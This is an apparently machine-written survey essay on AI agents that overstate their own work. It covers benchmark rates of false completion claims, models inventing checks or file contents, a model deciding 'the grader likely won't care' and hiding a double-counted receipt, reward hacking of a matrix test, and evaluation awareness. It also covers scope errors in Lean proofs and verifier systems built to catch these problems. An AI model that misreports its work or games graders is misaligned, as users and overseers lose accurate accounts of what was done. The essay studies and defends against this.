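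The card also describes Anthropic's review of summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest concerning pattern was that the model gave confident final answers that its private reasoning could not support. In one episode, Opus 5 guessed the answer to a puzzle about folding a cube and then gave the user an analysis of the cube's faces that it had never carried out. More rarely, it invented program output or file contents for work it had not done. These cases differ from scope errors because the model made up the check itself.

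A good score on one honesty test may not predict a good score on another. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Claude Fable 5, lists a dishonest code summary rate of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its runs. Both results can be right because the tests use different tasks.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding traffic.

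Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this awareness appeared to influence a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this changes the model's behaviour. Without an estimate, it is hard to know how much of an improvement in audit scores will carry over to ordinary use.

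### Possible causes in training

Ryan Greenblatt argues in the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that current agents oversell incomplete work because they pursue apparent success instead of actual success or honesty. Smyth and colleagues designed their benchmark partly to quantify this argument, and they suggest two ways training could produce such behaviour.

Agents may report partial reviews as complete because graders reward it. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever its grader scored well. If the grader sees a convincing summary but not the transcript, a false claim of completion can earn full marks, while admitting that 46 files remain unread may lower the score, so training would discourage the admission.

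The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing its raters without making it correspondingly more accurate. Anthropic found some evidence by using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions to examine an early version of Opus 5 as it audited expenses. The model noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice and planned to add a note. The tool's description at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model then reported the inflated total without a note. Anthropic applied the tool mostly to transcripts it had already flagged as concerning,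 so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs and misled the reader in 93.6%. The remedy evidently didn't solve the problem, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about the cause. Admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to leaving a possible task unfinished, and nobody has published OverclaimBench results for a GPT model trained without the remedy.

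The other possibility is that the model learned the wrong goal even though no grader rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, then "finish the task" and "report the task as finished" would have earned the same reward. A model that had learned the second goal would look fine until it was given a long, tedious task. METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks, which fits this account, but it fits the first one equally well, because a model also has more to gain from a false report when the task is hard. Anthropic's review of training counts somewhat against the second account for Opus 5, since during training the model sometimes reported work it hadn't done. Anthropic doesn't say in the card whether those episodes earned a reward.

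Limited effort probably explains why so many reviews were incomplete. Shen and colleagues (2025), cited in the OverclaimBench paper, found that training on short tasks can lead agents to stop early even when they have more steps available. External users who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it sometimes did less than they had asked. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a newer model, has a section on agents stopping before the work is done. But limited effort doesn't explain the false reports, because an agent that has opened 175 files can say so with no more work than it takes to claim it opened 221.

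None of this evidence isolates the cause, and Smyth and colleagues say testing it was beyond the scope of their study. One test would be to train two copies of a model on the same long tasks. The first copy's grader would see only the final report, and the second's would also see the transcript. If the first copy made more false claims, the likely reason would be that its grader couldn't see the transcript. The agents must not have access to the transcripts. When METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

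### How far the rates apply

OverclaimBench has only five tasks, and Smyth and colleagues designed them to elicit the behaviour. They used large nested folders and defects with evidence spread over several files, partly because real projects look like that and partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce false claims. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

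The open-weight results are less certain. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 61% of the planted defects when one company hosted it and 42% when another did. Smyth and colleagues also can't rule out that these models ran short of context. The test files are available only on request, to keep them out of future training data, so other researchers can't easily repeat any of the tests.

Rates of misreporting appear to be much lower in ordinary use than in OverclaimBench, where 54.6% of all runs ended in a misleading report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them, including cases where agents falsely claimed approval from a reviewing agent. The 2% covers every kind of coding session but only severe cases, so milder ones, such as not mentioning a few unread files, could be more common. Asking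 an agent to review several hundred files is also much closer to the benchmark than to the average coding session.

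## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

A mathematical proof can cover every case, while tests and file reviews cover only the cases somebody looked at. AI agents now write computer-checkable proofs of theorems and of claims about programs. But an agent still makes a scope error if it reports a checked proof of one statement as proof of a broader one.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as well as ordinary programs. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the language's central part as a small program called the kernel. The kernel checks every finished proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

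When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions it uses and a few axioms, the assumptions Lean takes as given. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and the file will still compile, so a reader has to check for gaps. A proof without gaps can still depend on a condition written into the theorem. If nothing can meet that condition, the theorem is true but may have no content, according to a lecture from VIASM (2026).

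The kernel has had bugs. In July 2026 someone published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture that the kernel had accepted because of one. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to their own account, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Such bugs are rare, and it is much more common for the formal statement not to match the informal claim.

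The kernel can't detect that mismatch. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it. This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

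### A sorting function that may lose numbers

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function f that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that it works. The agent proves this:

for every list x, f(x) is in ascending order.

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. So does a function that drops duplicates and turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The agent's function may be correct, but this theorem doesn't show that it keeps all the user's numbers.

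An obvious repair is to require the output to have the same length as the input, but [0, 0, 0] would then be an acceptable answer for [3, 1, 3]. Requiring the same distinct numbers as well still allows [1, 1, 3]. The specification has to count:

for every list x and every number v, f(x) contains v exactly as many times as x does.

Together with ascending order, this leaves [1, 3, 3] as the only possible output. The same holds for any list of numbers, because there is only one way to put them in ascending order. Two functions that meet the repaired specification can differ in speed but not in what they return. But if the list contains customer records sorted by age, the specification doesn't determine the order of two customers of the same age. A user who wants them to stay in their original order needs to add another condition.

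*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a 2026 position paper by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, describes a similar gap. One of its examples is a function in the Python mathematics library SymPy that should list every derangement of a sequence, meaning every rearrangement in which no item stays in its original place. The faulty version compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself. Given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0], in which nothing has moved.

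The specification by Amrollahi and colleagues requires that the function accept a candidate only if it is a derangement, meaning that no item is in its original place. The faulty code violates this requirement and the corrected code satisfies it. But as they acknowledge, a function that rejects every candidate would satisfy it too. They deliberately left out the converse requirement, that the function accept every derangement, because they wanted a specification that separates the faulty code from the repair. Citing the proof as evidence that the function finds every derangement would therefore be a scope error.

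### Proofs of a different statement

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) reported this on the Lean community's forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked there for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy".

Thomas Bloom, who lists Erdős's problems on a website, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which Erdős included in two problem collections in 1997. The harder one comes from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the proof didn't appear to settle it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known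 result.

The mismatch arose before anyone used Lean. Boris Alexeev of Harmonic believed that the formal statement faithfully captured the problem as the website worded it, or a slightly stronger version, and Bloom agreed that it matched something Erdős had asked. The proof therefore supports the claim that Aristotle solved problem 124 as the website stated it. A reader could easily take a headline about problem 124 to mean that Aristotle solved the problem from the 1996 paper, which the proof doesn't support.

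A Lean file can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena Project counted 290 results with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean files covered the main results, but a reader who saw Lean code beside a paper could wrongly assume that they did.

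The same question came up in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A single "exotic" sphere, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, would disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one such counterexample. The papers also claim that infinitely many exotic spheres exist, which doesn't follow from the existence of one.

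Even when the theorem stated in Lean matches the paper's, the Lean proof may use a different argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean proofs of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, and found that they didn't correspond. An AI that has to produce a Lean proof that compiles can change the argument in the process. The Lean proof still establishes its own theorem, but it doesn't check the written proof.

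Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so it rules out a method that translates everything faithfully, but a person can still confirm that a particular theorem has been translated correctly.

### Faults around a verified compression library

When the proof is about a program, the program also depends on other software. A 2026 case involves lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the result with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems is narrower:

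for all data smaller than one gigabyte, at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

The theorem rules out a compressor that damages the user's data. On its own, it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, since two functions that left everything unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover files produced by other programs, which matters a great deal because people open ZIP files from strangers. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

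kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified, and had the agent search for faults. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any of them cause a failure. In about 105 million runs it found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two faults around it.

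The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. A 64-bit number wraps round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes made the runtime reserve only 23. The program could then write past the end of that space, and a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault. The proofs about lean-zip remained valid because they assume that the runtime works. Lean 4.29.1, released in April, fixed the fault (Lean release notes, 2026).

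The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads a ZIP file's header, which no theorems covered. This code used the size given in the header without checking it, so a tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first checks the stated size against the file. The same check in lean-zip would have blocked both attacks, though other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

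kirancodes.me compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a verified core. Fuzzing found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but did find some in its unverified front end. In both cases the proofs were very good evidence about the code they covered. "lean-zip is verified" becomes a scope error when someone uses it to describe the whole program, including the header code.

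### The case for proofs over tests

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs because no finite set of tests can cover every input. Their example is Java's standard binary search, which contained an arithmetic overflow for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough list. A proof would catch that fault only if its model of the program included the limit on the size of Java's integers.

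They also measured how far proofs lag behind tests. On 20 tasks from Verina, a benchmark of small Lean programs, test scores rose to 100% or close to it over successive models from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Opus 4.7. Proof scores stayed below 10%, which means at most one proof in 20 tasks. The two scores measure separate abilities, because the models wrote their own programs for the tests but had to prove a supplied program correct.

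In a larger experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs and then tried to prove them correct. If 50 attempts failed, they had up to 50 more to prove the program wrong. The experiment used all 189 Verina tasks and 153 tasks from another Lean benchmark, VeriBench.

| Result | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
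| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |

The test results here are far from perfect, especially on VeriBench. Opus 4.6 passed the tests on 142 Verina tasks and proved its program correct on 29 of them. The other 113 programs have no known faults, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most are probably correct. The table therefore shows how rarely these models could prove their programs correct, and can't be used to estimate how often tests accept bad code.

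Proof rates also depend on the model and the setup. The original paper on *VERINA* reported that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but completed 4.9% of proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models finished specifications and had them write programs with proofs. The success rate was 27% in Lean but 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

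Agents that can run Lean, read its errors and search its library do much better than models without those tools. On CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks that require both a specification and a verified program, the best original result in 2025 was one completed task. *WybeCoder* (2026) reached 62.1% on a translated version that supplied the specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested agents based on Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the full benchmark. The best completed 59 tasks by CLEVER's own rules and up to 96.2% of the tasks whose specifications were sound, so finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle for small programs.

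### How often the specification is right

The restriction to sound specifications matters because Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. A program proved to meet one of those 80 specifications could still do the wrong thing.

CLEVER accepts an agent's specification only if the agent can prove it equivalent to the reference. Across several attempts, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 159 of the 161 tasks, but only 67 were provably equivalent to the reference. Faulty references explain much of the difference. In 13 other tasks, the English description allowed more than one reasonable reading, and the agent's reading differed from the benchmark's. The 159 is less certain than the 67 because the agents judged which specifications were defensible, though the researchers inspected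 Claude's judgments.

Proving that a specification is equivalent to a reference is also worthless if no program can satisfy the reference. Any other impossible specification is equivalent to it, so an agent that writes one passes. *WybeCoder* reports that most of the models it tested proved that 12 of the specifications in Verina could not be satisfied.

Agents do worse when they have no English description of the task and must decide which properties matter. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) asked five systems to rewrite Python programs in Lean and write theorems about what each program does. An LLM judge then compared the theorems with a reference set and scored each task from 0 to 1.

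| System | Files that compile | Stated theorems proved | Match with reference theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 100% | 23.7% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 11.4% | 0.098 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single call | 31.0% | 28.2% | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 4.3% | 0.156 |
| Leanstral v2 | 29.2% | 6.5% | 0.058 |

Every file from Codex and Claude Code compiled, but their theorems had little in common with the reference theorems. Their theorems could still be true, since an agent can prove something the curators didn't ask for. The scores for this comparison come from a judge that nobody calibrated against human ratings, and a different judge agreed only moderately with people. About 43% of the reference theorems also lacked complete proofs.

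The launch page for *VeriBench*, a benchmark from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, describes the most common faults its makers found when they drafted the reference files with an AI model. Some theorems had different names but the same content, and others held for any program, including a wrong one. A theorem that holds for any program can pass every check in Lean, but it gives no evidence about the program in question. Even a good theorem applies only to the Lean version of the program, and Miranda and colleagues caution that their benchmark doesn't certify the original Python.

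Amrollahi and colleagues concede that proofs don't remove errors in specifications, but argue that such errors are easier to find than gaps in a test suite. A specification is a single written statement, so reviewers can disagree about whether it captures what the user wants but not about its literal meaning. Their six specifications for real bugs had a median length of 28 lines, but they were chosen for clarity from about twenty attempts, and each covers one bug rather than everything the code should do.

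### Reading a claim that Lean checked a result

The argument for reviewing specifications is strongest when they are short. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, and Buzzard needed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it. But the theorem takes one line to state, and a mathematician who knows Lean can check that line without reading the proof.

Other statements are much harder to check. The Xena Project cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and he considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement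 was right. The proof is reasonable evidence against many mistakes, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But it isn't evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, like the missing condition in the sorting example.

Xena Project recommends four questions for anyone who wants to rely on Lean code, particularly code that AI wrote. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, which applies them to the website's own proofs, summarises them as follows:

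1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

A computer can answer the last three questions. Six kernels accepted all 26 Lean files behind the pages on the site that described results as machine-checked. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, so a proof's check holds for a particular version. The first question turned up the most scope errors, with 13 statements on the site's pages that went beyond what the Lean files proved.

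## Records and gates that tie a claim to its evidence

Comparing a claim with its check is easier if somebody has recorded the two together. Gao's five-part evidence record does this for a single test, but an agent's report may depend on dozens of tool calls. Luo and colleagues trained an agent to check its own work better, which still leaves the agent to decide what counts as proof. Several systems from 2026 instead record the evidence from outside the agent, and some also act as gates that reject claims the evidence doesn't support.

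### From a claim to its source

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* describes one of these systems, Sauron, which grades an agent's finished work against a list of requirements. In the paper's running example, a user asks a personal assistant to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. The assistant replies only that it has updated the report. One of the 30 requirements is that the Amazon total in the saved report match the account data the assistant retrieved.

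1. A model called the investigator searches the saved files and the transcript. It finds a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
2. It submits each finding as a claim, with a type of evidence (here, a value in a file or the result of a tool call) and the exact location of the source.
3. A separate verifier fetches the source from that location. It compares exact values mechanically and passes anything that needs interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the source.
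4. The investigator proposes the verdict "unmet". A final step accepts it only if the verified claims support it, and saves them with the verdict as a receipt.

If the investigator claims that the assistant emailed the report and the verifier can't retrieve the source the investigator cites, the verifier rejects the claim and returns the reason.

Step 3 checks whether the source contains what the claim attributes to it, and step 4 checks whether that settles the requirement. Suppose the requirement is that every total in the report match the account data. A claim that the grocery total matches could pass step 3 without settling the requirement, because it covers only one total. When Sauron grades a large group of requirements together, it uses an extra model call to handle words like "every". The model is instructed to take the claims as true and judge only whether they cover the whole set.

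*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) divides the judgment further, into whether a piece of evidence supports at least one necessary fact, whether it does so directly, and whether it is sufficient for the whole point. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A screen showing an edited document is evidence of what was displayed, but only reading the file shows whether the edit was saved. The agent's message that it has finished can suggest where to look, but it can't establish that a requirement is met.

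The test of Sauron used 100 recorded jobs by an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8. Two people had judged each of the 2,586 requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol doing the grading, Sauron caught 97% of the unmet requirements, and 94% of its "unmet" verdicts were right. Gandalf, the strongest existing system tested, caught 94%, and 90% of its "unmet" verdicts were right. Sauron cost $298 to run, and Gandalf cost $388. A judge that saw only the request and the assistant's reply caught 83%, but barely half of its "unmet" verdicts were right.

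The gap was wider on 637 pairs of recordings that differed only by a planted fault. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean recordings. Gandalf, even with the full transcript, caught 74% and falsely flagged 7%. In one kind of fault, a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the final files. Sauron caught every case, while Gandalf flagged the clean recordings more often than the faulty ones. The researchers wrote the faults themselves and acknowledge that the results don't show how Sauron would fare against an agent trained to exploit it.

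Most of Sauron's advantage seems to come from reading both the files and the transcript. Without the transcript, its combined score for the two kinds of accuracy fell by 0.15 from 0.96. Removing the check in step 3 lowered the score by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. The researchers didn't try removing step 4, which tests whether the evidence settles the question, so its contribution is unknown.

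### From a finished run to requirements

Sauron needs somebody to supply the requirements, while *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own. The system uses language models in six roles, but an ordinary program computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass.

In one task, an agent had to write a function that takes a matrix A of up to ten rows and finds its eigenvalue λ of largest magnitude and a matching eigenvector v, so that Av = λv within a small rounding tolerance. The function also had to run faster than the standard Python routine. The agent's program passed the benchmark's tests, and the verifier then examined it.

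1. One model turns the agent's account into a graph of claims that shows which claims depend on which.
2. Another writes the requirements for the final result. It sees the task and a description of the starting files but not the agent's account, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".
3. A critic attacks the list in both directions. It looks for a wrong result that would meet every requirement and for a right result that would break one.
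4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the outcome is good enough to count.
5. The program combines the outcomes into a verdict.

Here the requirement was the equation Av = λv. The check tried 4,083 arrays and found a matrix with two rows on which the program fails. Writing the rows as (a, b) and (c, d), the agent's shortcut for small matrices was

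v = (b, λ − a).

The formula is correct in exact arithmetic. In the failing example, a and b are both about −5.4 × 10²³ and c is −0.53. The true λ differs from a by less than 1, but the numbers the computer can store at that size are about 67 million apart. The computer therefore stores λ and a as the same number, λ − a becomes 0, and v scales to (−1, 0). The second entry of Av is 0.53, while the second entry of λv is 0. The verdict was "refuted", and the system saved the matrix so anyone could repeat the calculation.

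The benchmark's two correctness tests used the same random seed, so they checked only nine matrices, one of each size. Its speed test generated hundreds more but discarded the answers. Sun, Chen and colleagues call the program reward hacking. Carelessness is also possible, but the agent kept the faulty shortcut after one of its own later tests failed on a two-row matrix.

When the system can't settle everything, its certificate lists what remains open. The verdict is "partial" if every completed check passed but at least one necessary check was impossible. It is "unverified" if a check broke down, or if all the evidence came from the transcript and none from the delivered files. If some of the evidence is limited, the highest possible verdict is "supported" instead of "verified".

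Sun, Chen and colleagues first used the certificates to choose among five finished attempts at each of 89 terminal tasks. They counted 80 successes, compared with 74 for a system in which the same model scored the transcripts. The real difference may be smaller, because certificates with the same verdict can tie for first place, and a task counted as a success if any of the top-ranked attempts was correct.

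They also connected the verifier to a working agent, which could respond to failed checks before it finished.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, a selection | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The agent attempted each task once per condition, so some of these differences may be luck. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved six tasks on its own that it failed with the verifier. Runs with the verifier also took about ten times as long, and the study has no comparison with an agent given the same extra computing time.

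The verifier sometimes made the mistake of checking an agent's result against the agent's own work. One task was to rank documents by their similarity to a query and report the fifth. The agent got the ranking wrong, but the verifier, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, confirmed the answer because it matched the agent's recorded ranking. That match didn't show that the ranking was correct. When the verifier ran on the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, it gave a verdict of "partial". In another task, both models accepted a recovered database because it agreed with the agent's own repaired copy.

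### A map from the claim to the work

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for human reviewers who want to see the evidence for an agent's work and judge it themselves. The tool draws a graph for the reviewer, whereas LiveLedger shows a search agent its open requirements.

The graph has three layers. The bottom layer holds the raw records of messages, tool calls and results. The middle layer groups these records into units of work, such as a command with its output, and the top layer groups those units into phases such as inspecting, editing and testing. Labelled arrows connect the parts. For example, a "checked by" arrow runs from a change to the test that checked it, and a "supports" arrow runs from a piece of evidence to a claim.

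In one case study, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. The agent's final report mentioned one passing test run, but a graph of the agent's work showed two stages of testing. The first run covered the order of the visits. The agent then noticed that it hadn't considered missing points, added a safeguard, and wrote a test for it. A reviewer could follow that graph's arrows back from the claim of completion and see which behaviour each test had covered.

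Kim and colleagues present two case studies and no measurements, so we don't know whether reviewers with the graph find more mistakes or work faster. A program copies the raw records, but a model decides how to group them and where to draw the arrows. An arrow marked "supports" is therefore another claim that someone may have to check, so Kim and colleagues keep the raw records one click away.

### Ten claimed fixes

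Without such a record, a reader has to check the claim against the code. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, did this for AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents work together. A coordinating agent announces repairs to the others, often marked "PASS". In 179 announcements, Lei and Lei found ten claims that the agent had changed a particular file, and they searched the code for each change.

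The expected code was in the named file in six cases. In two more, a wider search found it in other files. In the ninth, it was in a file with the right name, but in a directory the search hadn't covered. In the tenth, the text was in the searched code all along, and Lei and Lei can't reproduce the failure they first recorded. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt the agent's account of where its changes were, but doesn't show that any of the ten was missing altogether.

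Ten cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such claims are wrong. The 95% interval around the six out of ten runs from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei point out that these were all the claims of this kind on the platform, but that doesn't show that other agents would have a similar rate. They also operate the coordinating agent themselves. One of their other tests required the file's last change to come no earlier than the announcement, so an agent that repaired the file and then announced the repair would normally fail it.

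Their search is also narrow. Nobody ran the repaired code, and finding a security setting in a file shows only that the text is there, not that the defect is gone.

### Which rules a mechanical check can settle

A text search can show whether a line exists, but not whether a repair is adequate. Someone has to sort requirements into those a fixed procedure can decide and those that need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) examines whether language models can do this sorting.

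In one of the study's examples, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. A program that looks only for the word "conflict" would approve disclosures nobody had assessed. This is a worse mistake than using an LLM judge to compare the dates, which wastes a little money, because the program's approval looks like any other and nobody reviews it.

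Rhodes collected 832 requirements from six sources. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) classified each one as checkable or as needing judgment. Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

- On clear cases, such as simple formatting instructions, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99.
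- On 231 requirements from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Llama called 145 of them checkable and GPT-4o called 41.
- On 73 rules for a deployed credit agent, it was between 0.38 and 0.64, but all four models leaned towards calling rules checkable. Of the 24 rules that needed judgment, GPT-4o wrongly called 71% checkable, Sonnet 62%, Llama 46% and Opus 29%.

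GPT-4o was thus the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name database fields. The rule "MUST NOT set customer_consent_logged=True without explicit consent" reads like an instruction to look up a value, but that value doesn't show whether the customer consented.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulations but did not make them reliable. On 71 requirements where the instructions turned disagreement into agreement, the models were right 57.7% of the time. Answering "checkable" every time would have scored 74.6%. The answers counted as correct for the regulations came from another language model, which makes these accuracy figures less certain but doesn't affect the finding that the models disagree. A person also classified 53 whole FINRA rules. The models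 disagreed about as much on those, but there they all tended to be cautious.

### Testing the check instead of asking another judge

One remedy is to write the check a rule seems to call for and compare its verdicts with those of an LLM judge on new cases. Rhodes tried this on the AI Act. The gate admitted 43 checks that had agreed fully with the judge on the first set of cases, and 79.1% of them were for rules that really were checkable. But 16 of the 43 were for rules on which the judge gave the same verdict every time. Of the other 27, 66.7% were for checkable rules, hardly better than the 62.2% among all rules on which the verdict varied.

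Agreement shows that the check reproduces the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. Suppose the judge treats customer_consent_logged=True as proof of consent. A program that reads the same field will always agree with the judge, but neither establishes what the customer said. Rhodes makes the stronger claim that the share of checkable rules did not change as agreement rose. The share was 55.6% in the group with the lowest agreement and 79.1% in the group with the highest, so that claim is overstated, but the 27 rules support the main point.

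Rhodes's alternative, COVER, begins with the rules that all four models call checkable, but treats their agreement only as a nomination. A model writes a check for each rule, and the check must pass four tests:

1. It must do some work of its own. A check that just asks a model whether the agent gave improper advice and repeats the answer fails.
2. It must read facts that the surrounding system recorded and the agent can't write.
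3. Changing one of those facts must change the result in at least one case.
4. Rewording the record without changing its meaning must leave the result the same.

A rule whose check fails any test goes to a judge. The second test excludes the consent rule because the agent writes customer_consent_logged, so checking that field would only show that the agent's record matches its own claim. *Record Sufficiency* relies on a related result by Zhao and colleagues: a record written only by the party under audit can't show that nothing was left out.

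Of the credit agent's 73 rules, unanimous agreement admitted 41, seven of which needed judgment. COVER admitted 20, three of which needed judgment. It rejected five of the seven bad nominations, but 85% of its admissions were correct, compared with 83% for agreement alone. That difference could easily be chance, so COVER is safer mainly because it admits fewer rules.

A check can also pass all four tests and still cover only part of its rule. One of the agent's rules had three clauses, and its check covered only one. Reporting a pass on that check as compliance with the whole rule would be a scope error, and Rhodes acknowledges that detecting the gap would require bringing back a judge.

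The evidence for COVER is thin. It comes from one credit agent's rules and 36 artificial records that Rhodes generated, and the finding that all the models are biased in the same direction depends on 24 rules. The four models first tested are old. Rhodes later added a small model trained to reason before answering, which did worse, classifying 92% of the 24 rules as checkable. Rhodes tested no current frontier model. Rhodes works for a company, Confidential Core AI.

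### What the gates reject by mistake

Keeping the records costs little. Zhu and Chang measured an extra 0.021% of the model's running time and 9.9 kilobytes per transaction for their receipts. A larger cost comes from correct work that a gate turns away. *Bounded Loops* (2026) defines two error rates for a gate:

α = P(pass | the work is defective), β = P(reject | the work is correct).

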